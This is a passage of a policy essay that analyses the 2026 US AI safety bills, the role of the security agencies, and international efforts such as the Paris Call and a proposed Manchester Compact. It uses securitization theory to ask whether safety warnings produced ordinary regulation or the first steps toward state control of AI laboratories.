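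The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), about two months after Amodei's first essay. Its limits on how fast AI capabilities grow closely match what the campaign wanted, and no earlier bill had directly addressed that growth. Without the campaign, Congress would probably still have considered audits and a shutdown power, but perhaps not these limits.

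### Whether the security agencies would have to obey

Hashim and colleagues describe the three bills as rules for companies that develop AI, but don't say whether the bills also cover the security agencies' own AI work.

This matters less while the agencies buy most of their advanced models from private companies, because a rule covering every model a company trains would also cover the ones it sells to them. It would matter much more if the NSA or the Pentagon began training frontier models in secret. A law that covered only commercial models, or only models for public release, could then leave the state as the only developer not bound by the law.

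The bills put a civilian department in charge, whereas the June 2 executive order gave the NSA a leading role. A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give the security agencies a larger role and treat AI the way the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Defense and intelligence agencies would join scientific and health agencies in setting hazard levels for models. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and the proposal notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work.

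Critics of safety warnings expect a danger to everyone to become a matter for the national security agencies, and the framework comes closer to that than the three bills do. But it would have those agencies help define the hazards rather than run the companies. It also objects that legal protections written for military equipment could shield AI companies when their models fail. That is a reason to hold the companies to stricter rules when they sell to the military, and an exemption for security work would prevent such rules.

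### Attempts at international agreement

Governments outside the United States answered mostly with diplomacy. On November 9, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

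Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*) said Britain would pursue the compact as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

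Burnham's proposal is the closest of the three to a textbook attempt at macrosecuritization. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and asked nations to agree that humans must always stay in control. But he asked for principles rather than emergency measures. He also indicated that an international agreement should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). So the immediate effect of his appeal to humanity's safety was to delay regulation in Britain.

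Nathan Sears's theory suggests that these efforts will achieve little unless the great powers join them. The G20 and the United Nations at least include both the United States and China, while the Paris Call includes neither. The United States was among the countries that called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945, but in 2026, when it had most of the leading AI companies, it stayed out of the Paris Call.

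The two powers took one joint step in September, when they arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents during the Chinese president's visit to the United States. Amodei welcomed it. But Trump soon rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline can stop an accident from becoming a war without requiring either country to slow its AI development. It fits Sears's account of how governments behave when each still sees the other as the main danger.

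### Ordinary regulation or the first steps toward control

On one reading, the warnings led mostly to ordinary politics. Lawmakers drafted bills, a consumer protection agency opened an investigation, and diplomats wrote declarations. No official responded by proposing to merge or seize the laboratories. The government in the best position to take control dismissed the warnings and told the companies to police themselves. This is closer to what Methmann and Rothe found in climate politics than to what happened with the atomic bomb.

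Even this reading gives the campaign too much credit if it counts the bills as results already achieved. In early December, the two strongest had been introduced only days before. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, which made some kind of law more likely, but Trump could still veto it.

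The other reading, which follows a worry of Dwarkesh Patel's, is that the campaign encouraged Congress to create AI safety powers that a later government could use for other purposes. An evaluator with an employee's access would know how a company trains its models and where its weaknesses are. An official who can halt training can also threaten to halt it to get something else. In the Pentagon dispute, a law about dangerous models would have given Hegseth a much better excuse than the one about sabotage.

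One change during the campaign supports this reading. Amodei wanted the evaluators to come from independent groups, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The SAFE AI Act would send government employees instead. The purpose may have been to make the evaluators less dependent on the companies, but the state would still have a larger role than Amodei had suggested.

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt AI work almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. This gap is also a concern, because an official could stop a company more than a year before most of the new system was in place.

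A regulator can quickly become a manager. In July 2008, Congress created the agency that took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that September. But the law explicitly allowed the agency to do so, and Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable power in the three AI bills. US bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have worked closely with private companies for decades, usually without taking them over.

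A law can even reduce the government's power. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's existing practice into law. If it also included published standards and a right of appeal, companies would be better protected than they were in June. Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Rasser (2026) used the June shutdown to argue for a middle course in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Without a law, officials may only be able to do nothing or shut AI down.

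The first reading fits the events of 2026 better, but the second is a prediction about how officials will use powers they don't yet have. Their behavior under a new law would help decide between them. The first reading would gain support if the regulator applied the same published tests to every company, lifted its orders once a company had fixed the problem, and lost some cases in court. So would it if the security agencies had to follow the same rules for their own models.

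The second would look more likely if Congress added an exemption for classified work, or if the evaluators passed what they learned to the military for its own use. An order that kept a model from the public while the Pentagon went on using it would be stronger evidence, unless the danger came only from public access. An order halting one company's training during a contract dispute would also be stronger evidence, especially if competitors with equally dangerous models received no such order.
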